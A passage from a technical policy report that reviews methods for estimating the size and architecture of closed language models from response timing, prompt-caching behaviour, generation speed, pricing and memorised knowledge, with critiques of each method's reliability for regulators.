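NightVision used between 10^11 and 10^12 tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10^11. At $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. In 2024, measuring the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have. Its largest token count amounts to about 20 billion requests, which would take almost eight months at 1,000 requests per second.

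Nearly all of this cost comes from estimating the width. The timing stage used 10 million tokens, or about $10 at the same price. Spending more on timing hardly improved the results for larger models, which suggests most of the remaining error comes from differences between the models and the formula, which extra measurements can't remove.

A regulator could avoid the large bill by requiring the provider to state the model's width. The depth estimate would then depend partly on the provider's statement being true, and the regulator would still not know how fast the hardware is.

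### From the laboratory to commercial services

Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on any closed commercial model. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters, and their widest had a width of 4,096, a third of GPT-3's. They ran each model on a single chip they controlled, sending one request at a time. They acknowledge that the timing estimates need a calibrated serving setup, and that they have not tested those estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments.

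NightVision also needs log probabilities to estimate width, and most leading models no longer return them. Without the width, timing can give at best the product of depth and width, and only if the outsider knows β.

A commercial service adds delays of its own. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, divide the time to first token into three parts: network and gateway time, waiting in a queue, and the actual computation. Only the computation depends directly on the model's architecture. Their study is about whether response times let customers spy on one another, so they did not try to infer the size of any model. But they did measure how much longer three live services took to respond when a prompt was very long instead of only 64 tokens:

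| Model | Delay from about 16,000 tokens | About 98,000 tokens | About 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 s | 1.44 s | 1.41 s, 2.07 s and 2.54 s in three runs |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.04 s | 0.38 s | Not measured |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 s | 0.76 s | Not measured |

One problem with estimating depth from these figures is the spread between runs. The longest prompts delayed Claude Haiku 5.5 by 1.41 seconds in one run and 2.54 in another, a factor of 1.8. The 1.41-second run was even slightly faster than a separate run with 98,000 tokens. If the model was the same throughout, the service around it must have changed. The averages within each run were fairly precise, so a researcher who did only one run would have had little warning of the problem.

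The delays also grew much more slowly than the square of the prompt length. In the run that tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with both 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, a prompt eight times longer caused a delay about 7.5 times longer, where NightVision's formula would predict 64 times. For the OpenAI and Google models, prompts six times longer caused delays eight to nine times longer, where the formula would predict 36. The providers may be splitting long prompts across many chips or using forms of attention that need less computation. Or the models may be so wide that attention doesn't yet dominate the computation at these lengths. The published figures don't show which of these explanations apply, but they suggest that the formula would not transfer easily to these services.

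Response times also change over the weeks after a launch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from late 2025 on open models that many companies host. First-token times and generation speeds for the same named model varied by host, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. Several models also responded faster at the end of the study than in their first week after launch, apparently because hosts had tuned their systems. Several of the researchers work on AI Ping, which collected the data and directs requests to competing hosts, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. They also could not confirm that every host ran identical weights. Still, a regulator who saw a service speed up could not assume that the provider had switched to a smaller model.

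### What prompt caching reveals about design

Timing is more dependable when an outsider can compare a service with itself. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions or an earlier conversation. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's work on that text and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second response tends to arrive sooner.

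In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this speed-up at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of random letters, which no one else was likely to have sent. In half of the measurements the prompt was entirely new, and in the other half they had already sent the same prompt or one with the same beginning. They reported caching only if the chance of seeing such a large difference in response times without it was less than one in 100 million.

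The researchers found caching at eight of the providers. At seven, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle learn whether another had recently sent a particular text. They told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented that their chat models shared a cache only within a customer's organization, and the audit results matched this.

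The audit also revealed something about the design of text-embedding-3-small, a closed OpenAI embedding model. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which is useful for search. Some are encoders, in which every token takes in information from the whole text. Others are decoder-only, like nearly all chat models, so each token takes in information only from the tokens before it.

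A decoder-only model computes the same numbers for "The bank was" in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", because those numbers don't depend on later words. It can store them after the first sentence and reuse them for the second. In an encoder, "steep" and "closed" affect the numbers for "bank", so numbers stored from the first sentence would be wrong for the second.

OpenAI's embedding model responded faster to texts that shared a beginning with an earlier text but ended differently. Gu and colleagues checked that the embedding changed along with the ending, which ruled out the service returning a stored answer. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture, but they concluded that it was decoder-only, assuming the model was a transformer. The assumption matters because some older kinds of neural network also process text from left to right and could reuse computation in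 the same way.

When the team sent identical text several times, the embeddings in the unusually fast responses also differed slightly from most of those in the slower ones. The researchers think the service may store its cached work at lower precision. If so, the difference is a sign of reuse that doesn't depend on timing alone.

This inference avoids most of the problems with estimating size. It doesn't require reference models, a formula for prefill time, or knowledge of how fast the chips are, since faster chips would speed up both new and repeated prompts. Network delays and queues add noise, but they affect both groups of prompts, and the team collected the two kinds of measurement in random order. The speed-up can be any size, as long as it is clearly detectable.

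But a negative result is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues saw no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though the service reported that it was reusing cached text. A provider may also choose not to cache at all, so the absence of a speed-up would not show that a model was an encoder.

Fahey (2026) had similar trouble in *CacheProbe*, which tested three providers in late 2025. Two of them reported cached tokens in their responses, and OpenAI's reports confirmed caching that the timing test missed. At Groq, a company that hosts open models, cached prompts took longer on average than uncached ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46). Fahey's test counted this as a detection because the two sets of times clearly differed. The test used by Gu and colleagues would not have counted it, because it required cached prompts to be faster. Fahey also found that all three providers kept different customers'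 caches separate when customers used the providers directly. This protects privacy but would not prevent the inference about design, which needs only one customer's account.

A regulator could use such a test to contradict a provider that had documented an embedding model as an encoder. The test would rarely settle a dispute about a chat model, since almost all chat models are decoder-only. Prefix caching works in both dense and mixture-of-experts models, so the test would not show which kind a provider was running.

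## Estimating size from generation speed and price

Larger models generally generate text more slowly and cost more to use. Outsiders can measure a service's speed in tokens per second and look up its price, so they have often used both to guess the size of closed models. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company has published its model's size. Such guesses have since become harder because companies now sell the same model at several speeds and prices.

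### Why larger models write more slowly

NightVision timed prefill, but generation speed depends on decode. During decode, the chip has to load the active parameters from memory again for every token, because the cores that do the arithmetic can hold only a tiny part of the model at once. With a single request, this loading takes far longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center chip, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each parameter needs only two operations per token.

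Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research organization Epoch AI, gives a simple formula for a dense model on one chip with short prompts:

t = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

Here t is the time per token, N is the number of parameters, and p is the number of bytes that store each one. B is the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the chip's speed in operations per second. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The first term is the time for reading the parameters, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so t is the longer of the two times.

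An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, one reading takes about 21 milliseconds, so the model can write about 48 tokens per second. Three quite different models would fit this speed equally well:

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 16 | 70 GB | 48 |
| 70 billion | 8 | 70 GB | 48 |
| 140 billion | 4 | 70 GB | 48 |

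Providers of closed models rarely publish how many bits they use to store each parameter, so even an outsider who knew the exact chip could only narrow the model's size to a fourfold range.

### What else changes the speed

The chip can read the parameters once and use them for every request in a batch. By the formula, an H100 can handle about 300 short requests at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. At 600 requests, each token would take twice as long, so a model with 35 billion parameters would look like one with 70 billion. But a provider has little reason to run batches that large, because a second copy of the model on another chip could serve the extra requests just as cheaply.

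Long conversations are a bigger problem. The chips store intermediate results for earlier tokens separately for each request and read them back to generate each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a dense open model with 123 billion parameters, these results take up 36 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chips spend more time reading these results than reading the model's weights. A customer can't see how long other customers' conversations are.

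In a mixture-of-experts model, the batch also affects how many parameters the chips read, because different tokens use different blocks, or experts. If each token uses one expert in every s, and the choices are random, the expected share of experts that the chips read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For a model that uses one expert in 32, the share rises quickly:

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read |
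|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 96% |

So the chips read only the active parameters when the service is almost idle, but nearly all of the model's parameters when it is busy. The speed of a busy service therefore depends on the total parameter count as well as the active one.

Providers also split large models across many chips. Dividing the 70 gigabytes in the example among eight H100s would cut the reading time from 21 milliseconds to 2.6. The chips would also have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes at least 7 microseconds. In a model with 80 layers, that adds about 2 milliseconds per token. The total would be roughly 5 milliseconds, so an outsider who assumed a single chip would think the model was about a quarter of its real size.

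These exchanges limit how much speed a provider can gain by adding chips. Erdil derives from this a rule of thumb that the highest practical speed of a dense model is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the smallest model by the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, describes the rule as far from exact but useful for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

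To estimate size from speed, an outsider has to apply the rule in reverse, which squares any error. If a model runs twice as fast for a reason unrelated to its size, the estimate will be a quarter of the true size.

One such reason is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. The acceptance rule guarantees that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the wording doesn't reveal its use. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens, which varies with the prompt.

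Special hardware has a similar effect. Groq's chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, and Groq served open models two to three times faster than the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips. OpenAI now offers its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from Cerebras, another specialist manufacturer. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model runs up to 14 times faster on this service than on the standard one, at up to 750 tokens per second. Under the square-root rule, a 14-fold difference in speed would suggest about a 200-fold difference in size, even though the model is the same.

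A provider can also sell extra speed without announcing any special chips. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page lists speeds up to 2.5 times the standard rate and states that the model is the same, with only "a faster inference configuration". OpenAI's *Fast mode* page lists the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard price. An outsider who assumed that the standard and fast speeds came from different models would conclude that the slower model was about six times larger.

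A high speed can still provide some evidence against a declaration. Erdil calculates that H100s could serve Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, at no more than about 122 tokens per second with 8-bit parameters and speculative decoding. If a provider declared a dense model of that size on H100s and served it at 300 tokens per second, a regulator would have good reason to question the declaration. A low speed wouldn't contradict a declaration, because a provider can serve even a small model slowly to save money. The comparison also requires knowing which chips the provider uses, which an outsider can't learn from the speed alone.

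### A test on models of known size

Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, timed several commercial models whose designs they knew. Most of the tests took place in autumn 2022. To reduce the effect of queues and network delays, they used the fastest of several attempts. They also ran models of the same design on NVIDIA A100 chips with identical software:

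| Model | Parameters | Layers | Time per token on the provider's service | Time per token on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 J1-Grande | 17 billion | 50 | 21 ms | 38 ms |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 52 billion | 64 | 57 ms | 54 ms |
| OpenAI davinci | 175 billion | 96 | 30 ms | 81 ms |
| AI21 J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 76 | 42 ms | 64 ms |

OpenAI's davinci was more than three times the size of Anthropic's model, yet it ran almost twice as fast on the commercial services. Judging by speed, Anthropic's model would have seemed the largest of the four. Narayanan and colleagues attribute davinci's speed to optimizations in OpenAI's service, since the advantage disappeared on equal hardware.

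Comparing two models from one company worked better, though not well. With most of the noise removed, J1-Jumbo took twice as long per token as J1-Grande. Under the square-root rule, that would make it four times larger, but it was actually more than ten times larger. J1-Grande's response times varied so much that it was often slower overall than J1-Jumbo. Sending many requests at once could also double the response time of Anthropic's model.

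The A100 results suggest that even perfect control of the hardware would not be enough to infer a model's size from its speed. J1-Jumbo has slightly more parameters than davinci but about a fifth fewer layers, and it took about a fifth less time per token. This fits Erdil's analysis, in which depth slows generation more than width does.

### What the prices of open models show

Many companies host the same open models, so outsiders can compare prices with known sizes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, did this in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), using prices from around the end of 2024. The prices are for a million tokens, with three input tokens for each output token:

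| Open model | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |

The most expensive host of the 70-billion-parameter model charged over three times as much as the cheapest host of the model nearly six times its size. Amazon's Bedrock service also charged different prices for two models of the same size, $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for its successor, Llama 3.1 70B.

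MIRI was unsure why prices for the same model differed so much. Its possible explanations include differences in speed and reliability, existing corporate contracts, more efficient software, and hosts that secretly quantize the model.

Size predicted price much better at Deep Infra, a low-cost host, where it accounted for about 90% of the variation. The fit was better still when MIRI used only the lowest price any host charged for each dense model. Those prices were close to $0.03 plus $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters. Competition should push the lowest price toward the cost of running the model, although MIRI cautioned that the cheapest hosts may be losing money.

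MIRI examined five mixture-of-experts models. Three were priced like dense models with sizes between their active and total parameter counts. The other two cost more than even their total parameter counts would predict. The price of a mixture-of-experts model therefore doesn't translate directly into either count.

Closed models lack this kind of competition. Artificial Analysis, which tracks AI services, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at the same price from all four companies that sell access to it. Prices may be well above running costs. Narayanan and colleagues found that commercial prices were up to ten times their estimates of running costs, though the prices presumably also had to cover training. MIRI roughly estimated that the original GPT-4's price was between one and ten times the cost of running it.

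Companies also change prices for reasons unrelated to size. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens at standard speed and $150 in fast mode. Vaughan's *GPT-5.6 Price Restructuring* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5, released the same month, cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Grok's developer presented as a comparable model. Grok may be smaller, or its developer may have accepted a lower margin to win customers.

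Any relationship between price and size also goes out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten per year. Some of that fall presumably comes from smaller models reaching the same scores, so the price per parameter may have fallen more slowly.

### Estimates for closed models

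Three groups of estimates show how much depends on the method:

| Closed model | Source | Based on | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Erdil | Speed and price | About 200 billion |
| GPT-4o | MIRI | Price | At most 2 trillion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Erdil | Speed and price | About 400 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MIRI | Price | At most 2.8 trillion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Premoli and colleagues | Price | 1.6 trillion (0.2 to 12) |
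| Claude Opus 4.6 | Premoli and colleagues | Price | 46 trillion (14 to 150) |
| GPT-5.2 | Premoli and colleagues | Price | 74 trillion (10 to 530) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Premoli and colleagues | Price | 145,000 trillion (20,000 to 1,000,000) |

In the 2024 article, Erdil noted that GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while the earlier GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. He calculated how fast and how cheaply NVIDIA's H200 chips could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming each chip cost $3 per hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size. The estimate used a reported design for GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and assumed that GPT-4o had similar proportions. Erdil warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two.

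The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends more on guesswork about profit. At about 60 tokens per second and $15 per million output tokens, a very efficient provider might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 without losing money. Erdil estimated a much smaller size largely because he expected Anthropic to charge well above cost.

MIRI's figures give the size of the largest dense model that a host could have served at that price without losing money, judging by the cheapest hosts of open models. MIRI expected most of the real sizes to be lower, so its figures are compatible with Erdil's but too loose to confirm them.

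*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, presented in June 2026) fitted a curve to the input prices of models with known sizes, then used it to estimate unknown sizes. The fit was moderate, accounting for 45% to 58% of the variation within each year. Price rose much more slowly than size, so small differences in price led to large differences in estimated size. Doubling the price quadruples the estimate for 2026 models and multiplies it by about eight for 2025 models.

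Premoli and colleagues acknowledge that the result for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong, because no other model in their data was nearly as expensive. But some of the less extreme results are also hard to believe. Erdil estimated in 2024 that serving a model with about 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2, which has 74 trillion parameters according to the curve, is priced at $14. Cheaper hardware and a sparser design could explain part of this roughly 200-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

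Nobody appears to have checked any of these estimates against an official figure or published weights. The closest case is Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion for each of those two. An informal forum estimate from 2025 had put Grok 4 at 1 to 2 trillion, which is too low if the reported figure is right. But that estimate relied mainly on how much memory the likely servers had, so it is weak evidence of how accurate methods based on speed or price are.

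## Estimating size from what a model has memorised

A company can change the speed or price of its service without changing the model behind it. The facts a model knows are harder to change, because the model stores them in its parameters. Two researchers have therefore estimated the size of closed models from the text of their answers alone. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts and first estimated that GPT-5.5 had almost 10 trillion parameters, then cut this to 4.7 trillion after other researchers found problems with the scoring. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested how well models remembered famous texts and gave only minimum sizes, such as 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6.

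### Why obscure facts need parameters

A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, and better training can teach a small model to do this as well as an older, larger one. But no model can work out by reasoning alone that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810. A model that reliably answers such questions without looking anything up must have stored the answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts to measure how much they can store. The limit was about two bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it held even for models quantized to 8 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter with a different method.

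These limits alone provide very little information about a particular model's size. If a town could date from any of 500 years, its founding year takes about nine bits to store, or four or five parameters. A model could store the answers to 1,400 such questions in only about 6,300 parameters. The size estimates therefore also assume that a model which has memorised the founding year of one obscure museum has memorised a huge number of equally obscure facts that the questions didn't cover.

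There is good evidence that recall rises with size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 dense open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 79% of the variation in recall. But Llama models consistently recalled more than the trend predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used obscure questions that have more than one documented answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best open model above 1 trillion.

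Recall also seems to be a more stable guide to size than price or general ability. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no detectable improvement in recall among models of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points per month at a given size.

### Li's test of obscure facts

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Some came from GPT-5, but most of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. Li assigned the questions to tiers by testing them on six reference models of increasing ability:

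| Tier | Least able reference model that knew the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
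| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located |

A model's overall score A is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of open models:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. In the revised paper, α is 0.159 and β is 0.242. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − β) / α)

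GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4,700 billion parameters.

Because the score is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the estimated size. With the slope of 0.147 in the paper's first version, a score five percentage points higher multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.05 / 0.147), or about 2.2. With the revised slope, it multiplies the estimate by about 2.1.

The revised line fits 93 open models from 19 developers, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.910). To test it, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true size nine times out of ten, extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

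The line can capture most of the variation (an R² of 0.910) and still be wrong by a factor of three for many models, because the largest of the 93 models is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. Among mixture-of-experts models alone, R² falls to 0.67, and most leading closed models are probably of this type.

Li also left some models out of the 93 because they refused abnormally often or because later training had damaged their recall. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model would belong in that group. The paper's full results include some very large errors:

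| Open model | True size | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 642 billion |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 58 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |

With reasoning switched off, V4 Pro looks about an eighth the size of V4 Flash, although it is actually more than five times larger.

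### The replication and the scoring floor

Soon after Li published the first version, two other researchers reran the analysis with Li's own code and found two main problems.

The first was an undisclosed scoring floor. In that version, a model lost one point for a wrong answer and none for a refusal. A small model that got 5 out of 100 hard questions right and guessed wrongly on the other 95 would score −90% for that tier. The paper stated that negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. Small models guess more often, so the floor mostly raised their scores and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead in score over the largest open models translates into a much larger lead in size. Without the floor, five more points would have multiplied the estimated size by only about 1.5.

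The second problem was flawed questions. The researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. Most asked about a computer scientist who shared a name with another researcher. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys have superseded its answer.

Correcting both problems changed the estimates for the largest models most:

| Model | True size | Li's first version | After the corrections |
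|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unknown | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion |

The two researchers did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. Their 90% interval ran from about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and they took the change as a sign that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815, so someone who chose the scoring rule by its fit to known models would have kept the floor.

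### Li's reply and the revised estimates

Li accepted the criticism. In a public reply, he explained that he had produced the paper, code, data and website with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He also listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, including these:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Models used for the line | R² | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
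| None | No effect | All open models | 0.91 | 7.6 trillion |
| Half a point | Yes | All open models | 0.92 | 8.3 trillion |
| Half a point | No | All open models | 0.88 | 3.1 trillion |
| One point | Yes | All open models | 0.92 | 8.8 trillion |
| One point | No | All open models | 0.78 | 1.9 trillion |
| None | No effect | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.67 | 10.4 trillion |
| One point | No | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.80 | 2.6 trillion |

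The estimates range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and comparing how well the rules fit open models does little to narrow that range. The rules that give 3.1 and 8.3 trillion differ only in the floor, and their R² values are 0.88 and 0.92. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

In the revised paper, Li dropped the penalty, which also makes the floor irrelevant, and removed 89 faulty questions. He now describes the results as rough bands. The new method is better, mainly because it leaves fewer settings to adjust. But the no-penalty estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 7.6 trillion parameters in the reply to 4.7 trillion in the revised paper. Li reports that removing the faulty questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so most of the fall must have come from other changes.

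The revised paper, which Li again produced largely with an AI agent, still has inconsistencies. The text gives an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B, while the results table gives 86 billion.

The replication supported several of Li's broader findings. Recall rises with size across open models, and it has not improved over time among models of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts recall better than the active count does, though the advantage was smaller in the replication than Li's R² values suggested. Recall would therefore be a useful complement to speed, because the total count is an item on the EU's *Model Documentation Form* and is difficult to infer from how fast a model writes.

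### Estimates beyond the largest open model

Even with perfect questions, the sizes of the largest closed models would be hard to estimate. The largest open model in Li's calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, and only two of the sizes used are around or above 1 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the largest open model, so it depends on the calibration line staying straight in a range where nobody has checked it.

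There is some reason to doubt size estimates for the largest closed models, because they depend most on tier 6, where open models offer little guidance. GPT-5.5 answered at least 95% of the questions correctly in each of the first five tiers, so its lead over open models comes mainly from tier 6, where it scored 67%. Among open models, tier 6 scores rise by only about eight points for every tenfold increase in size.

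Tier 6 also depends on a closed model, because it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and the smaller reference models did not. Gemini's 94% score on this tier therefore partly reflects how Li built the test, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the estimates.

Here are some of the revised estimates for other closed models:

| Closed model | Li's estimate | 90% interval |
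|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

Li warns that these intervals understate the uncertainty for any model above about 1 trillion parameters. The press report that implied about 3 trillion for Grok 4 falls inside Li's interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence of accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.6, the price-based range from Premoli and colleagues starts at 14 trillion, far above the top of Li's interval, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

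These problems would matter in a dispute. If OpenAI declared that GPT-5.5 had 800 billion parameters, that figure would fall outside Li's revised interval but inside the one from the replication.

New open models may reduce the need to extrapolate. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, published in August 2026, ranked the open model Kimi-K3 first among 32 models, ahead of every closed model tested. If the largest open models have now memorised as much as the leading closed ones, a new calibration could cover many closed models directly. The ranking is only weak evidence of this, because it came from a different test and included only six closed models.

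### Nikolić's test of famous texts

Obscure facts may appear in one developer's training data but not in another's. Nikolić, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, avoided this problem by using 37 texts that almost every large model has seen many times, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. He showed each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word. Larger models tend to get more of these right.

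Nikolić measured accuracy on each text at six fragment lengths, both directly and relative to the model's accuracy on four obscure recent works. This gave 444 numbers per model. He then used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which a set of measurements varies most, to reduce them to a single score z. For 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

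N ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62 × z)

where N is again in billions. R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two. This is better than Li's record, but on far fewer models, all of them dense and none above 405 billion parameters.

The approach assumes that all the models saw the famous texts about equally often. Nikolić can't inspect the training data, so he checked whether models agreed on which texts were easiest to complete. They mostly did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. This shows that the models saw the famous texts in similar proportions. The check would not reveal a developer that had trained on all the classics twice as often as everyone else, since the order of the texts would stay the same.

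### Minimum sizes for mixture-of-experts models

Nikolić argued that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters at a time, should recall no more than a dense model with the same total. He therefore expected a formula for dense models to give only a minimum for the total size of a mixture-of-experts model.

Nikolić calculated the minimum size in two ways and took the higher result. The first is half the size given by the formula, because none of the estimates for dense models had been wrong by more than a factor of two. The second comes from comparing the model with each of the 19 dense models, text by text. For example, if the model does significantly better than a dense model with 405 billion parameters, Nikolić concludes that it has at least 405 billion parameters in total.

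He tested this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reported that every minimum was below the true size. The results for five of them show how much the gap varied:

| Open model | Total parameters, as Nikolić lists them | Minimum | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 405 billion | 40% |
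| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 111 billion | 28% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 111 billion | 11% |

The first row appears to contain an error. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, and its listed size is eight times 22 billion. The experts in Mixtral share some of their parameters, so the true total is smaller. Li lists Mixtral 8x22B at 141 billion, which would make the minimum of 151 billion about 7% too high. The method would then have succeeded for 15 of the 16 models.

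One failure by 7% is still a good record, but it shows that these minimums are not guarantees. In the tests on dense models, about 9% of the verdicts that one model was larger than another were wrong. The minimum for a new model can depend on the largest of the 19 dense models it appears to beat, so a single wrong verdict could set it too high. The argument that mixture-of-experts models can't outperform dense ones is also open to question, because Li found that mixture-of-experts models held slightly more knowledge than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

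### What the minimums reveal about closed models

Nikolić tested 21 closed models. Since he didn't know which of them were dense, he gave only minimums:

| Closed model | Minimum size |
|---|---|
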